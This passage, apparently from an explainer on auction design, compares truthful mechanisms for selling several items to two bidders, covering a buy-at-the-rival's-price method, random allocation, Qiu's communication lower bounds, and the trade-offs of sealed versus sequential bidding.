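In the first, both bidders report what each item is worth to them on its own. The bidder who reports the higher value for an item may buy it at the other's reported value. Each bidder then buys whichever of its available items it wants. Suppose bidder 1 values A at 4, B at 3 and the pair at 5, while bidder 2 values them at 2, 6 and 7. Bidder 1 may buy A for 2 and bidder 2 may buy B for 3. Both do so, and the allocation is efficient. Honesty is a dominant strategy because a bidder's report affects which items it may buy but not their prices, and without complements, an item that costs more than it is worth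 on its own is never worth buying.

This method does badly when the bidder with the higher values wants only a few items. Suppose bidder 1 will pay 5 for any one of ten items and nothing for additional ones, while bidder 2 values each item at 4. Bidder 1 gets the right to buy all ten but buys only one, so welfare is 5 when it could have been 41.

The second method gives each item to a bidder chosen by a coin toss. In this example, its average welfare is about 25. Qiu's mechanism allocates some items by coin toss and then uses the first method for the rest, with bidders reporting how much each item would add to what they already have. The first method does better than coin tosses when a bundle's value is close to the sum of its items' values, and the coin tosses make up for the first method's failures.

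Qiu proves that a randomised dominant-strategy mechanism still needs exponential communication to achieve an approximation factor of 1.0001, even with two bidders whose valuations belong to a subclass of gross substitutes. The positive results hold on average over the random draw, so a government that sells its spectrum once could get a much worse allocation.

### Sealed reports or questions in turn?

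A seller who wants truthful bidding to be a dominant strategy has a strong reason to collect all reports at once. But full reports are exponentially long, and short reports on fixed lots guarantee much less welfare.

A seller who accepts an ex post equilibrium can ask bidders questions in turn. This greatly reduces communication when bidders have gross substitutes valuations, but not in the worst case for general valuations.

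The weaker guarantee, ex post equilibrium, fails only if a rival reacts to earlier messages in a way that no honest bidder would. That risk is greater in a public auction among a few firms that know one another than in an auction where bidders cannot see each other's answers. Fadel and Segal note that hiding messages can help make honesty a dominant strategy but makes no difference to an ex post equilibrium.

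Qiu's limits are for auctions with public messages, so they do not cover auctions in which the auctioneer keeps bidders' answers secret. Dobzinski and colleagues knew of only one mechanism that benefits from secrecy, for auctions with several copies of each item. Bidders would also have to trust the auctioneer not to leak their answers. If the auctioneer bases each question on earlier answers, the questions may reveal what other bidders have said.
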